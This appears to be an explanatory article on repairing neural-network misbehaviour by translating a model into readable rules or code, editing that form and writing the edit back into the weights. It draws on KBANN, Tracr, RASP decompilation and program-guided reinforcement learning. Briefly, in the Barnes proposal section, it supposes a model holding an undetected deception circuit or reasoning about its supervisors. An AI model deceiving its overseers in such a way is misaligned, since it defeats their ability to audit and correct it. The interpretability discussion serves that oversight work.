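# Repairing AI misbehavior by editing a readable form of the model and writing the edit back into its weights

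## What it means to edit a readable form and write it back

A neural network computes by doing arithmetic on a large collection of numbers, which aren't labeled with what they do. When a network misbehaves, its developers usually train it on more examples, which adjusts the numbers. Researchers can instead translate all or part of the network into something a person can read, such as a set of rules, a program or a list of named concepts. Someone edits the part of this readable form that describes the misbehavior, and a formula, a compiler or a training run then turns the edited description into changed numbers. This last step is called write-back or recompiling.

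Researchers valued readable models before today's AI. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based model had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk. The rule reflected a real pattern, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care lowered their risk. Anyone could delete that rule, and in a logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per patient attribute, the fix was to change a single weight. The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew ways to train it out of them. But they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else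 in them needed fixing.

### Weights, activations and layers

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while the network runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes from each input, so they change with the input. A layer is one stage of this computation. It multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on.

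Most large language models are transformers, whose layers all read from and write to one running vector per position in the text, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, give the update that each layer makes. With h for the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling, it is

new h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

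Attn is the attention step, which moves information between positions in the text. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything the layers have added so far. This lets researchers isolate one contribution and change it.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a version that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes a weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to the frozen one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

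None of this makes the weights readable. A single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain, so the matrix has no equivalent of the single rule that the pneumonia researchers could delete.

### Four steps on a network of 209 weights

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tried the steps of such a repair on a small network with 11 inputs, 16 hidden units and 209 weights in all. The network predicted death within a month for simulated patients with a bleed around the brain. Liu and Yang planted a flaw by lowering the recorded risk in the training data for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. This imitated deaths that go unrecorded when patients go home to die. The trained network put the log-odds of death in this group 1.60 below those of a network trained on correct labels, so the odds were about a fifth of what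 they should have been.

The first step is to describe what the network does. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, using a tool for running calculations on the network, fitted an additive model (one that sums a separate contribution from each input) to the network's predictions. It then searched for patients whose predicted risk differed from that sum, and found the women farmers over 65 in all six runs. This gives a short description of the network, made up of ordinary risk factors and a reduction in predicted risk for that group. The edit deletes the reduction from the description.

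To write the edit back, a script by Liu and Yang took the hidden unit the network needed least, turned it into a switch that comes on for the group, and refitted the output layer. This changed 29 of the 209 weights. Liu and Yang ran audit and repair as separate experiments and told the script which group to correct. The last step is to test the result. The group's log-odds rose by 1.51, close to the target of 1.60, and those of other patients changed by 0.13 on average.

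For any one patient outside the group, the 0.13 shift is nearly negligible, because it changes the odds by about 14%, while the repair multiplied the group's odds by 4.5. But the group is only 4% of the patients. Averaged over all patients, the intended change is about 0.06 and the unintended change is about 0.12, so by this measure the repair had a larger effect outside its target than inside it.

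### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Write-back changes a model's weights based on an edited description of the model. Prompting changes only the input. Steering changes activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a vector to the residual stream at every step, and its effect stops when the operator switches it off. A developer can read and edit the description without writing anything back. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, describes a medical assistant that overemphasizes a patient's cough and ignores a long flight. The proposed system traces the error to internal features for lung infection and then corrects it by steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.

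Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights using examples and produces no description of what changed. On Liu and Yang's network, it altered 207 of the 209 weights and raised the group's log-odds by only 1.20. Fine-tuning also requires a hand-built loss (the error score that training minimizes) and a choice of which weights to train, as *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) points out, whereas an edit through internal features requires knowing which components read the flawed feature. Fine-tuning and write-back can overlap, since training can also write an edit into the weights if the edited description supplies the training targets.

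### Measuring a repair

Research on knowledge editing, which changes single facts in language models, already has measures for three properties of a repair. *MindBridge* (2025) calls them reliability (efficacy in the table below), generalization and locality, and defines each as a share of cases. Durability and faithfulness can be defined the same way. Let f be the original network, g its readable form, f′ the repaired network and f″ the repaired network after further training on other data. The wanted output is y*, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

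| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | average of 1[f′(x) = y*] over the cases used to make the edit |
| Generalization | average of 1[f′(x) = y*] over paraphrases and related cases |
| Locality | average of 1[f′(x) = f(x)] over unrelated inputs |
| Durability | average of 1[f″(x) = y*] over the edited and related cases |
| Faithfulness | average of 1[g(x) = f(x)] over a chosen set of inputs |

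Locality compares the repaired network with the old one, not with the truth, as *HoReN* (2026) makes explicit. An edit that happens to correct a second error therefore lowers the locality score. *HoReN* also combines efficacy, generalization and locality into one score, their geometric mean. An edit with perfect efficacy and generalization but a locality of 0.95 scores 0.98, which may not be as good as it sounds.

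When outputs are numbers, faithfulness is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the description reproduces. With the calculation tool, Astra's descriptions of networks of up to 38,401 weights reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.98. Even at 0.98, the typical error is 14% of the spread in the network's outputs, and at 0.88 it is 35%. Any such score depends on which inputs one chooses, and does not measure whether the description works the same way as the network. As Barez and colleagues warn, two networks can give the same outputs by different internal algorithms, so a readable stand-in may contain features that the original lacks.

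### Where unwanted change comes from

Call the edited readable form g′. The total change that a repair makes to the network is then

f′ − f = (g − f) + (g′ − g) + (f′ − g′)

The equation holds because g and g′ cancel. It is useful because it separates the intended edit, g′ − g, from two kinds of error. The difference g − f is reading error, where the original description was wrong about the network. The difference f′ − g′ is writing error, where the new weights fail to do what the edited description specifies. For outputs such as words, which can't be subtracted, each bracket can stand for the set of inputs on which its two terms disagree.

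Some models avoid both errors. A generalized additive model predicts by summing one curve per attribute. These curves are both the readable form and the working model, so editing a curve changes the model in exactly the same way. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician edited a pneumonia model of this type to remove the effect of asthma, so that it predicted an average risk for asthmatics.

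With a neural network, errors in translating the model into a readable form can outnumber the repairs. Suppose a flaw affects 100 of 10,000 inputs, and the readable form disagrees with the network on 500 of the others. Even if an editor corrects the flaw perfectly and a compiler builds a new network from the edited form without error, the new network will differ from the old one on 600 inputs. Of those changes, 100 are repairs and 500 are translation errors. Efficacy, the share of flawed cases repaired, is 100%, and locality, the share of other cases left unchanged, is about 95%.

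Some of those 500 changes might be harmless, and a few might be improvements. Still, the description would have to match the network on more than 99% of inputs for there to be fewer mistranslations than repairs. The requirement is stricter for rarer flaws, and the flaws that ordinary testing misses tend to be rare.

### Replacement and patch

The example assumed replacement, which builds the new network from the edited description. A patch keeps the old network and adds only the difference that the edit makes:

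f′ = f + (g′ − g), plus any writing error

The sum no longer includes reading error. Where the edit doesn't change the description, g′ equals g, and the network keeps its old output even if the description was wrong about it. In the example, the network returns to its original behavior on the 500 mistranslated inputs.

Researchers already do this with activations. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that encodes an activation vector h as a few readable features z and decodes them again, and applies edits as

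h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder and z′ the edited features. If the edit multiplies a feature by α, the formula adds α − 1 times that feature's contribution: nothing when α is 1, and the whole contribution with its sign reversed when α is 0. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture in h stays in h. Substituting the decoded vector for h would have thrown it away, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the substitution can alter the model before any intended edit takes place.

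The same choice arises for larger parts of a model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable component to stand in for a language model's MLPs. A full replacement model runs on the stand-in's outputs alone, while a local replacement model adds the reconstruction error back and so keeps the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains.

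A patch, however, can be only as accurate as the description of the flaw it corrects. Astra's estimates of the discount for women farmers ranged from −1.60 to −2.00, and a patch built on −2.00 would overcorrect by 0.40. A patch also leaves in place everything that nobody read, including any second mechanism that produces the same misbehavior. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which analysts examine 30% of a model's computation, find no circuit for deception and conclude that there is none. If there were such a circuit in the other 70%, patching the part they examined would not remove it.

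The drawback of a patch is that, even when written without error, it leaves the repaired network exactly as far from its description as the old one was (f′ − g′ = f − g). Replacement is riskier for ordinary behavior, but afterward the developers know what they have built, at least to the extent that the write-back worked.

### A proposal to rebuild the whole network

That last consideration motivated an early and ambitious plan, *Reverse-engineering using interpretability*, which Beth Barnes posted on 29 December 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Barnes credited the idea to discussions in a reading group. Under the plan, developers train a large network that they do not trust, then use interpretability tools to describe in plain language what each of its components does. They correct the description, for instance by removing any part that reasons about human supervisors.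 Then they build a new model from small networks, one for each component, each trained to imitate a person following that component's description. One component might take the locations of windows, wheels and car bodies in an image and return the probable locations of cars. A final round of training distills these networks into a single one, which should need about as much compute to run as the original.

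Barnes's main claim is that rebuilding a network from an interpretation turns mistakes in the interpretation from failures of safety into losses of performance. If auditors misread a network and then deploy it, it still has the behavior they missed, whereas developers who rebuild it from a mistaken description get a component that works badly. This seems right when the description omits behavior that the network has, but it is less convincing when safety depended on the omitted part. If the original network refused some dangerous requests through a mechanism that nobody described, the rebuilt one would lack those refusals, and a test of general performance might not show it.

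Barnes acknowledged several difficulties. Building a new model that can compete with the original requires understanding basically everything the network does, which may be more than an audit requires. The network may represent the world in ways that no person can follow. Training so many components takes a great deal of computation and human labeling. It is also hard to choose the right level of detail. A description at the level of single logical operations preserves performance, but people can't use it to judge whether the whole model seeks power. A description in large blocks is easy to judge but hard to get exactly right. The plan also assumes that a trained component will imitate its human model faithfully on new inputs of the same kind.

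Others thought the basic ambition was misplaced. Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, argued for very modest ambitions in safety plans that depend on turning networks into fine-grained pseudocode. Barnes had already allowed for a compromise in which developers rebuild the components they understand and leave others as black boxes if they seem safe. Barnes suggested starting with a smaller experiment still, replacing the output of a curve detector in a well-understood vision model with a number chosen by a person and measuring how far accuracy falls over a hundred or so images.

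## Inserting, retraining and extracting rule sets

About thirty years before Barnes's proposal, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin built most of the same cycle for networks of a few thousand weights. Their system, KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), turns a set of if-then rules into a network and trains it on examples. A companion method then extracts rules from the trained network. Towell and Shavlik wanted to correct rules that experts had got partly wrong, so they used training to edit the rules. But their formulas show what it would take for a person to edit the extracted rules and write them back into the network.

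### From a rule to weights and a threshold

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, give each conclusion in the rule set its own unit. The unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds the products and subtracts a threshold. It then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which is near 1 when the sum is well above the threshold and near 0 when it is well below.

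For a rule whose conditions must all hold, each condition that must be true gets the weight ω and each condition that must be false gets −ω. The threshold is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4 because it worked well in their tests.

For the rule "A is true if B, C and D are true and E is false", the weights on B, C, D and E are 4, 4, 4 and −4. P is 3, so the threshold is 10.

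| B | C | D | E | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Activation of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |

If any one of several conditions is enough, the threshold is ω/2, or 2. When two rules have the same conclusion and each has several conditions, KBANN gives each rule a separate intermediate unit. Otherwise, some conditions from each rule could together trigger the conclusion even though neither rule is fully satisfied. KBANN also adds links with weights near zero between neighboring layers, so that training can bring in inputs that the rules left out.

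Editing a rule at this stage takes almost no work. Deleting the condition on E requires only setting a single weight to zero, while deleting the condition on D requires setting a weight to zero and lowering the threshold from 10 to 6.

Writing the rules into the weights introduces some error, because "true" comes out as 0.88 instead of 1. This matters when a rule's conditions are themselves the conclusions of other rules. Five such conditions, each at 0.88, give a weighted sum of 17.6, which is below the five-condition threshold of 18, so the unit's output stays below one half even though all five conditions hold. A larger ω would prevent this, but it would also push the units' outputs closer to 0 or 1, which makes the units harder to train.

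### How training revises the rules

KBANN trains the network by backpropagation, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A network built from rules starts with activations near 0 or 1, even where the rules are wrong. With the usual squared error, the correction at an output unit contains the factor a(1 − a), where a is the unit's activation. If a is 0.98 and should be 0, this factor is about 0.02, so the weights hardly change. Towell and Shavlik therefore used the cross-entropy error function, whose correction lacks that factor.

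A user can also protect rules from training. KBANN freezes the incoming weights of any rule that the user marks as true by definition. Towell and Shavlik describe a softer method too, which they left out of these experiments. It adds a penalty for moving a weight w away from its initial value w₀:

penalty = λ × sum of (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

No single weight can add more than λ to the penalty, so a few large corrections add less to it than a small drift in every weight. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, likewise recommends letting weights decay toward their initial values instead of toward zero. Either method might help preserve an inserted repair during later training.

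Training doesn't always correct a bad rule. Towell and Shavlik (1993) tested this in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, using an artificial problem with 432 examples in which the right answer depends on whether exactly two of six conditions hold. They inserted 15 corrupted versions of the correct rule, and in seven cases the network couldn't learn even its training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the whole concept from 47% of the examples. Swapping one necessary condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause the failure.

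In tests on DNA data, KBANN still beat an ordinary network after Towell and Shavlik added one irrelevant condition to its rules for every two original ones. It lost its advantage once they reversed about 30% of the conditions. Shavlik concludes that KBANN is better at discarding wrong information than at discovering missing information. An editor who is unsure about a condition is therefore probably better off leaving it in, so that training can discard it if it is wrong.

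### Reading the rules back

After training, the weights are no longer multiples of 4. The obvious way to extract rules from a unit is to list every combination of inputs that pushes it over its threshold, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even with a cap on its output, this search returned about 300 rules for each DNA problem.

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of these rules were variations on one pattern, "at least M of these N conditions are true". Their M-of-N method looks for that pattern directly:

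1. Group a unit's incoming weights by size, and replace each weight with its group's average.
2. Remove any group that can't change whether the unit passes its threshold, or that no training example needs.
3. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the thresholds, to make up for the changes.
4. Write each unit as a rule, replacing weights with simple counts where possible.

Shavlik gives the example of a unit Z with a threshold of 11. After grouping, inputs A, C and F have weights of 6.1, and B, D, E and G have weights of 1.1. If at most one of A, C and F is on, the weighted sum can't exceed 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. If two are on, it is at least 12.2, which is above it. The four weak inputs therefore never change the result, and the rule is "Z is true if at least 2 of A, C and F are true".

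The method assumes that each unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. It also assumes that training has not changed what each unit stands for, since the names in the extracted rules come from the inserted rules. A network with random starting weights violates these assumptions, so Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, limit the method to networks built from rules.

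### Promoters and splice junctions

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA in front of a gene, where the enzyme that copies the gene attaches. The promoter data contain 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and half of the sequences are promoters. Fourteen rules from the biological literature require particular letters in two "contact" regions and a further pattern called the conformation. The rules are so strict that they reject all 106 sequences, and are therefore right only about the half that are not promoters.

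A splice junction is a boundary between a part of a gene the cell keeps when it makes a protein and a part it cuts out. The dataset has 3,190 sequences of 60 nucleotides each, and most tests used 1,000 of them. The starting rules classify 61% correctly.

*Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) lists the errors on the promoter problem when each sequence in turn is held out of training. *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)*, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, gives error rates for the splice-junction problem, with a tenth of the examples held out at a time.

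| Method | Promoter errors, of 106 | No junction | Kept-to-cut boundary | Cut-to-kept boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 | 4.62% | 7.56% | 8.47% |
| Ordinary network | 8 | 5.29% | 5.74% | 10.75% |
| Nearest neighbor | 13 | 31.11% | 11.65% | 9.09% |
| Decision tree (ID3) | 19 | 8.84% | 10.58% | 13.99% |

KBANN classified four more promoter sequences correctly than an ordinary network did, which is weak evidence of an advantage. In a separate test with 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate was 7.5%, about twice the rate in the table. Half of the splice-junction examples contain no junction and a quarter fall into each of the other two classes, so the overall error rates on that problem are about 6.3% for KBANN and 6.8% for the ordinary network. The inserted rules helped most when data were scarce. With few examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the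 ordinary network's on both problems, but with the largest splice-junction training set it was two points higher.

Towell and Shavlik found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the extracted rules and the networks on held-out examples, for either promoters or splice junctions. On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions.

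The rules agreed with the network much less often on training examples that the network got wrong, giving the same answer in only 10% of promoter cases and 31% of splice-junction cases. These mistakes were rare enough to hardly affect the overall figures, but they are what a person repairing the network would be looking for. Someone reading the promoter rules would not have seen most of the network's errors. A new network built from those rules would have lost the errors by accident, while a patch would have kept them. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes weak links that fit quirks of the training data. A flaw that depends on large weights, as the asthma rule presumably would have, should be easier to see.

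### What a hand edit costs

The M-of-N method produced nine rules from the promoter network's 3,000 or so links, which Towell and Shavlik call "somewhat murky". The rules differ from the biologists' mainly in that they leave out the conformation and accept sequences that match only some of the required letters.

Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, made both changes to the original rules by hand, with no training. Dropping the conformation raised accuracy from 50% to 53.8%. Allowing one mismatch in each remaining pattern raised it to 73.6%, and allowing two raised it to 93.4%, but with three it fell to 84.9%. Ortega measured these figures on all 106 sequences. When a program chose the number of mismatches from 85 sequences and was tested on the other 21, accuracy still averaged 92.5%, close to that of the learning systems of the time. But Ortega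 got both ideas partly from the rules that KBANN and similar systems had produced.

Under KBANN's formula, writing Ortega's edit into the untrained network would change ten numbers. An M-of-N rule has a threshold of (M − ½)ω, so allowing two mismatches lowers M by 2 and the threshold by 8. The edit does this for eight patterns, which changes eight thresholds. Dropping the conformation changes one weight and one more threshold.

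How much a write-back disturbs a trained network depends on whether it replaces the weights or patches them. Replacement would change about 7% of the answers on the splice-junction training examples before the edit had any effect. A patch can change as little as one number. For example, if an editor wants unit Z to come on when at least one of A, C and F is true, rather than at least two, lowering its threshold from 11 to 4.9 is enough. One strong input then turns the unit on, while the four weak inputs together reach only 4.4, so their weights can stay as training left them. This works because the weights fall into two well-separated groups. If they were spread evenly, no single threshold would express the edited rule.

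### Programs that control a vehicle or play a game

Later researchers applied a similar cycle to policies, which choose an action in each situation. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents PROPEL, which looks for a policy in the form of a short program. Programs are hard to improve by small steps, because a slightly different program may behave very differently or not run at all. PROPEL therefore makes its improvements in a neural network and then returns to a program:

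1. Start with a program that controls the system, even if it does so badly.
2. Add a neural network to it, so that each action is the program's output plus the network's correction.
3. Train the network to increase the reward, leaving the program fixed.
4. Search for a new program that imitates the combined policy. The candidate program runs, the combined policy supplies the action it would have taken in each situation that comes up, and the search fits the program to those actions.
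5. Repeat from the second step with the new program.

According to PROPEL's convergence result, the average gap between its programs and the best program the language allows shrinks with more rounds, but only down to a floor. That floor depends on how inaccurately the search imitates the combined policy and how biased the estimated gradients are. In experiments that included simulated car racing, PROPEL's programs significantly outperformed those learned by earlier methods.

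VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns a neural policy into a decision tree but does not turn the tree back into a network. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, and it is trained to imitate the neural policy. VIPER runs the tree, uses the neural policy to label the situations the tree reaches, and refits the tree, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm.

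In both methods the readable form is also the working policy, as with the pneumonia model's curves, so write-back is needed only to repair the neural policy too or to continue training. PROPEL makes it easy to resume training from an edited program, because the program becomes part of the next combined policy. But the next search selects programs only by how well they imitate that policy, so it may return one without the edit.

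### Small inputs and a known vocabulary

The promoter network has 228 input units, each standing for one letter at one position, so every condition in a rule has an obvious meaning. KBANN's rules can't refer back to themselves, and they can't contain variables, so a rule that applies to any position needs a separate copy for each one.

The intermediate units also need names, which people must supply in advance. Towell and Shavlik found that if the starting rules lack a term the task requires, training broadens the meaning of an existing term to cover the gap, but the extracted rules still use the old name. An editor who deletes "minus-35", one of the two contact regions, might therefore delete something else that the unit had come to detect.

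## Compiling code into weights and decompiling weights into code

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, which makes it a better target for code than KBANN, which must copy a rule for each position. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss et al., 2021) builds on this with RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language in which each instruction stands for something a transformer layer can do. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. With such a compiler, write-back needs no training and adds almost no error. Extracting a program from an already trained network is much harder.

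### A three-line program and its matrices

A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the input. Two variables come built in: the tokens (the units into which a model divides text) and their indices, which are numbered from 0. Lindner and colleagues use a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives each position a 1 if its token is x and a 0 otherwise.
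2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages is_x over the selected positions.

Line 1 treats every position separately, so Tracr turns it into an MLP. Lines 2 and 3 move information between positions, so together they become an attention head. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. A variable with a fixed set of values, such as the token, gets one dimension per value. The dimension for the current value holds 1 and the others hold 0. A numerical variable gets a single dimension. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for frac_prevs.

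The MLP is a lookup table. It reads the token's dimensions and writes 1 into is_x if the token is x, and 0 otherwise.

An attention head gives every pair of positions a score, converts each position's scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values at the other positions using those weights. The conversion, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to e^score. Tracr's scores for this program are

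score(i, j) = 100 × S(i, j)

where S(i, j) is 1 if position i should read position j (here, if j ≤ i) and 0 if not. Tracr also puts a marker at the start of every input and gives it a score of 50, so that a position reads the marker only when it has selected nothing else. At the fourth position, four tokens score 100 and the marker scores 50. Each token gets a weight of almost exactly ¼, and the marker's weight is smaller by a factor of e^50. A second matrix determines what the head copies. It has one nonzero entry, which leads from is_x to frac_prevs.

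### Changing one line

The table follows the input "x a c x" through the original program and two edited versions.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output with "a" for "x" in line 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Output with < for <= in line 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

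Replacing "x" with "a" in line 1 changes two entries of the lookup table and leaves the attention head unchanged. Replacing <= with < in line 2 stops each position from selecting itself. With four positions, this changes the four diagonal scores in the score matrix from 100 to 0. The first position now has nothing to select, so it reads the start marker, where is_x is 0.

The program describes a compiled network almost perfectly, so the reading error is practically zero, and an editor can replace the network or patch it with the same result.

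Some one-line edits have no such simple counterpart. Suppose an editor joins two selections with "or". Adding their scores fails because a position that meets both conditions scores 200 and one that meets only one scores 100, so softmax gives the second almost no attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that, except in very restricted cases, no choice of scores in a single head solves this problem. RASP's original program for sorting lists with repeated numbers uses such an "or", so they had to rewrite it to break ties by adding a small multiple of the position to each number.

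Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in ways that make editing easier. Tracr reserves separate dimensions for each variable throughout the network, whereas trained networks tend to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues imitated superposition by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions while the other weights stayed fixed. The counting program still worked in 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean that they pointed the same way). It stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using one dimension per position. An editor who relied on the original program would therefore have looked for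 that variable in the wrong form, and could not have detected the change from the network's answers.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr often uses more layers than a program needs. The paper also converts compiled networks into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. RASP cannot express a probability distribution over the next token, which is what a language model outputs, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

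### Training networks that convert to code

A compiler requires an existing program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead learn the program by training a transformer restricted so that every setting of its discrete choices corresponds to code. Each attention head and MLP selects its inputs from a list of named variables and writes its output to new dimensions instead of adding it to existing ones. A basic attention head contains a table that maps each value at the reading position to one value to look for elsewhere. Other heads count matches, and the MLPs are lookup tables.

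Gradient descent can't switch directly between discrete options, so during training each choice is a weighted mixture of the options. Gradually lowering a setting called the temperature pushes each mixture toward a single option. After training, a script picks the most likely option for each choice and prints a Python program that computes the same function as the resulting network.

Friedman and colleagues trained such networks on seven tasks, with inputs of up to 16 tokens for two bracket-matching tasks and up to 8 for the rest. Accuracy per token was above 99% on five of the tasks, but only 76% on ranking tokens by frequency. The method also recognized names of people, places and organizations in short news sentences somewhat better than an ordinary transformer did (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1 against 70.5). But ordinary transformers were more accurate on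 most of the seven tasks, by more than 50 percentage points on the hardest version. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training procedure, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

The programs are readable in that a programmer can step through them with a debugger, but they are not necessarily easy to understand. One sorting program was about 300 lines long and relied partly on shortcuts, such as an attention head that looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling later ones.

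Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, restrict the network further to get shorter programs. The residual stream is a list of single numbers, the attention heads only copy, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. After training, they test whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a window, and they fit a short formula to each MLP. The formulas are easier to read than lookup tables, but because they are fitted, they are no longer guaranteed to match the network.

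Networks built from a design are also easy to turn back into code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) obtained Python code from a game-playing network that GPT-6 Astra had written. The code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states they tested.

Sutra, a programming language whose values are vectors, is meant to support the whole round trip from code to weights and back. Its programs compile to graphs of tensor operations (arithmetic on arrays of numbers), which gradient descent can train. Sutra's developer has written trained parameters back into source code, which recompiles to a network that matches the trained one to floating-point precision. So far this proof of concept works only for specific parameters in constrained training, not for arbitrary Sutra programs, and a decompiler for other networks is only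 planned. The match also doesn't show that a variable still means what its name suggests after training, which was a problem with KBANN's units too.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

A transformer trained in the ordinary way may not learn the program a person would write. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained transformers with those of RASP programs for the same tasks. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the patterns agreed to varying degrees, and only partly for reversing a string. Several groups then trained models to recover RASP programs from networks, but they used networks compiled by Tracr, which are much easier to decompile than trained ones.

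Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with transformers trained in the standard way. They begin with an exact translation. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position i is the sum of a token vector and a position vector:

h(i) = E t(i) + P p(i)

The columns of E and P are the vectors for each possible token and position, and t(i) and p(i) pick out the right ones. An attention head's score for positions i and j is h(i)ᵀQᵀK h(j), where Q and K are weight matrices. Substituting the sum for h splits the score into four terms. One of them is

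t(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) t(j)

The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for each token and shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. The other three terms give similar matrices for tokens and positions. The same substitution works in later layers, as long as a linear function can replace layer normalization, the rescaling step between layers.

This produces far too much code. For the task of finding the most frequent token, a network with one layer of four heads became 56 lines, and a network with four such layers became 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore remove every part that has little effect on the output and, where they can, replace the remaining tables with named rules such as "the two tokens are equal". Both networks then shrank to the same three-line program, which counts the tokens and outputs the most common one.

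Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network's answer at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The networks had one to four layers and were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, then tested on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they chose the network that performed best on the longer inputs. Of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, eight had a network that performed well on these inputs, and all eight networks were successfully decompiled. For simple formal languages, 14 of 17 networks performed well, and nine of the 14 were successfully decompiled.

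Success also varied with the random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks and decompiled 56 of the 80. They decompiled all ten sorting networks but only one of the ten that counted up from one number to another.

This is strong evidence that small transformers can learn simple programs, but it is less encouraging for repair. Replacing a network with a program that only just passes the 90% test could change a tenth of its answers before any edit. Worse, the networks that most needed repair, those that failed on longer inputs, almost never decompiled. Huang and colleagues retried six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, this time requiring a match only on short inputs. Three decompiled, but their programs didn't match the networks on long inputs and so couldn't explain the failures there.

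Their method also only converts weights into programs. A formula gives the tables from the weights, but there is no general way to reverse it. The sorting networks, for example, have at least 150 token vectors and 150 position vectors in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so the vectors must overlap. A change to Q and K that raises one table entry will therefore usually alter others. In a Tracr network, where nothing overlaps, the same edit changes only that entry.

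### Training a network to follow an edited program

Where no compiler exists, training can write a program into a network. Training only for correct answers doesn't determine how the network computes them, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) uses interchange intervention training, which also trains the network's intermediate steps.

The developer first decides which part of the network should hold each program variable. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. The program runs on the base, but one of its variables takes the value it would have had on the source. The network also runs on the base, with the activations in the matching part copied from its run on the source. If the network follows the program, the two outputs agree. In the counting program, take "x a c x" as the base and "x a a" as the source. Taking is_x from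 the source should change the last output from 1/2 to 1/4.

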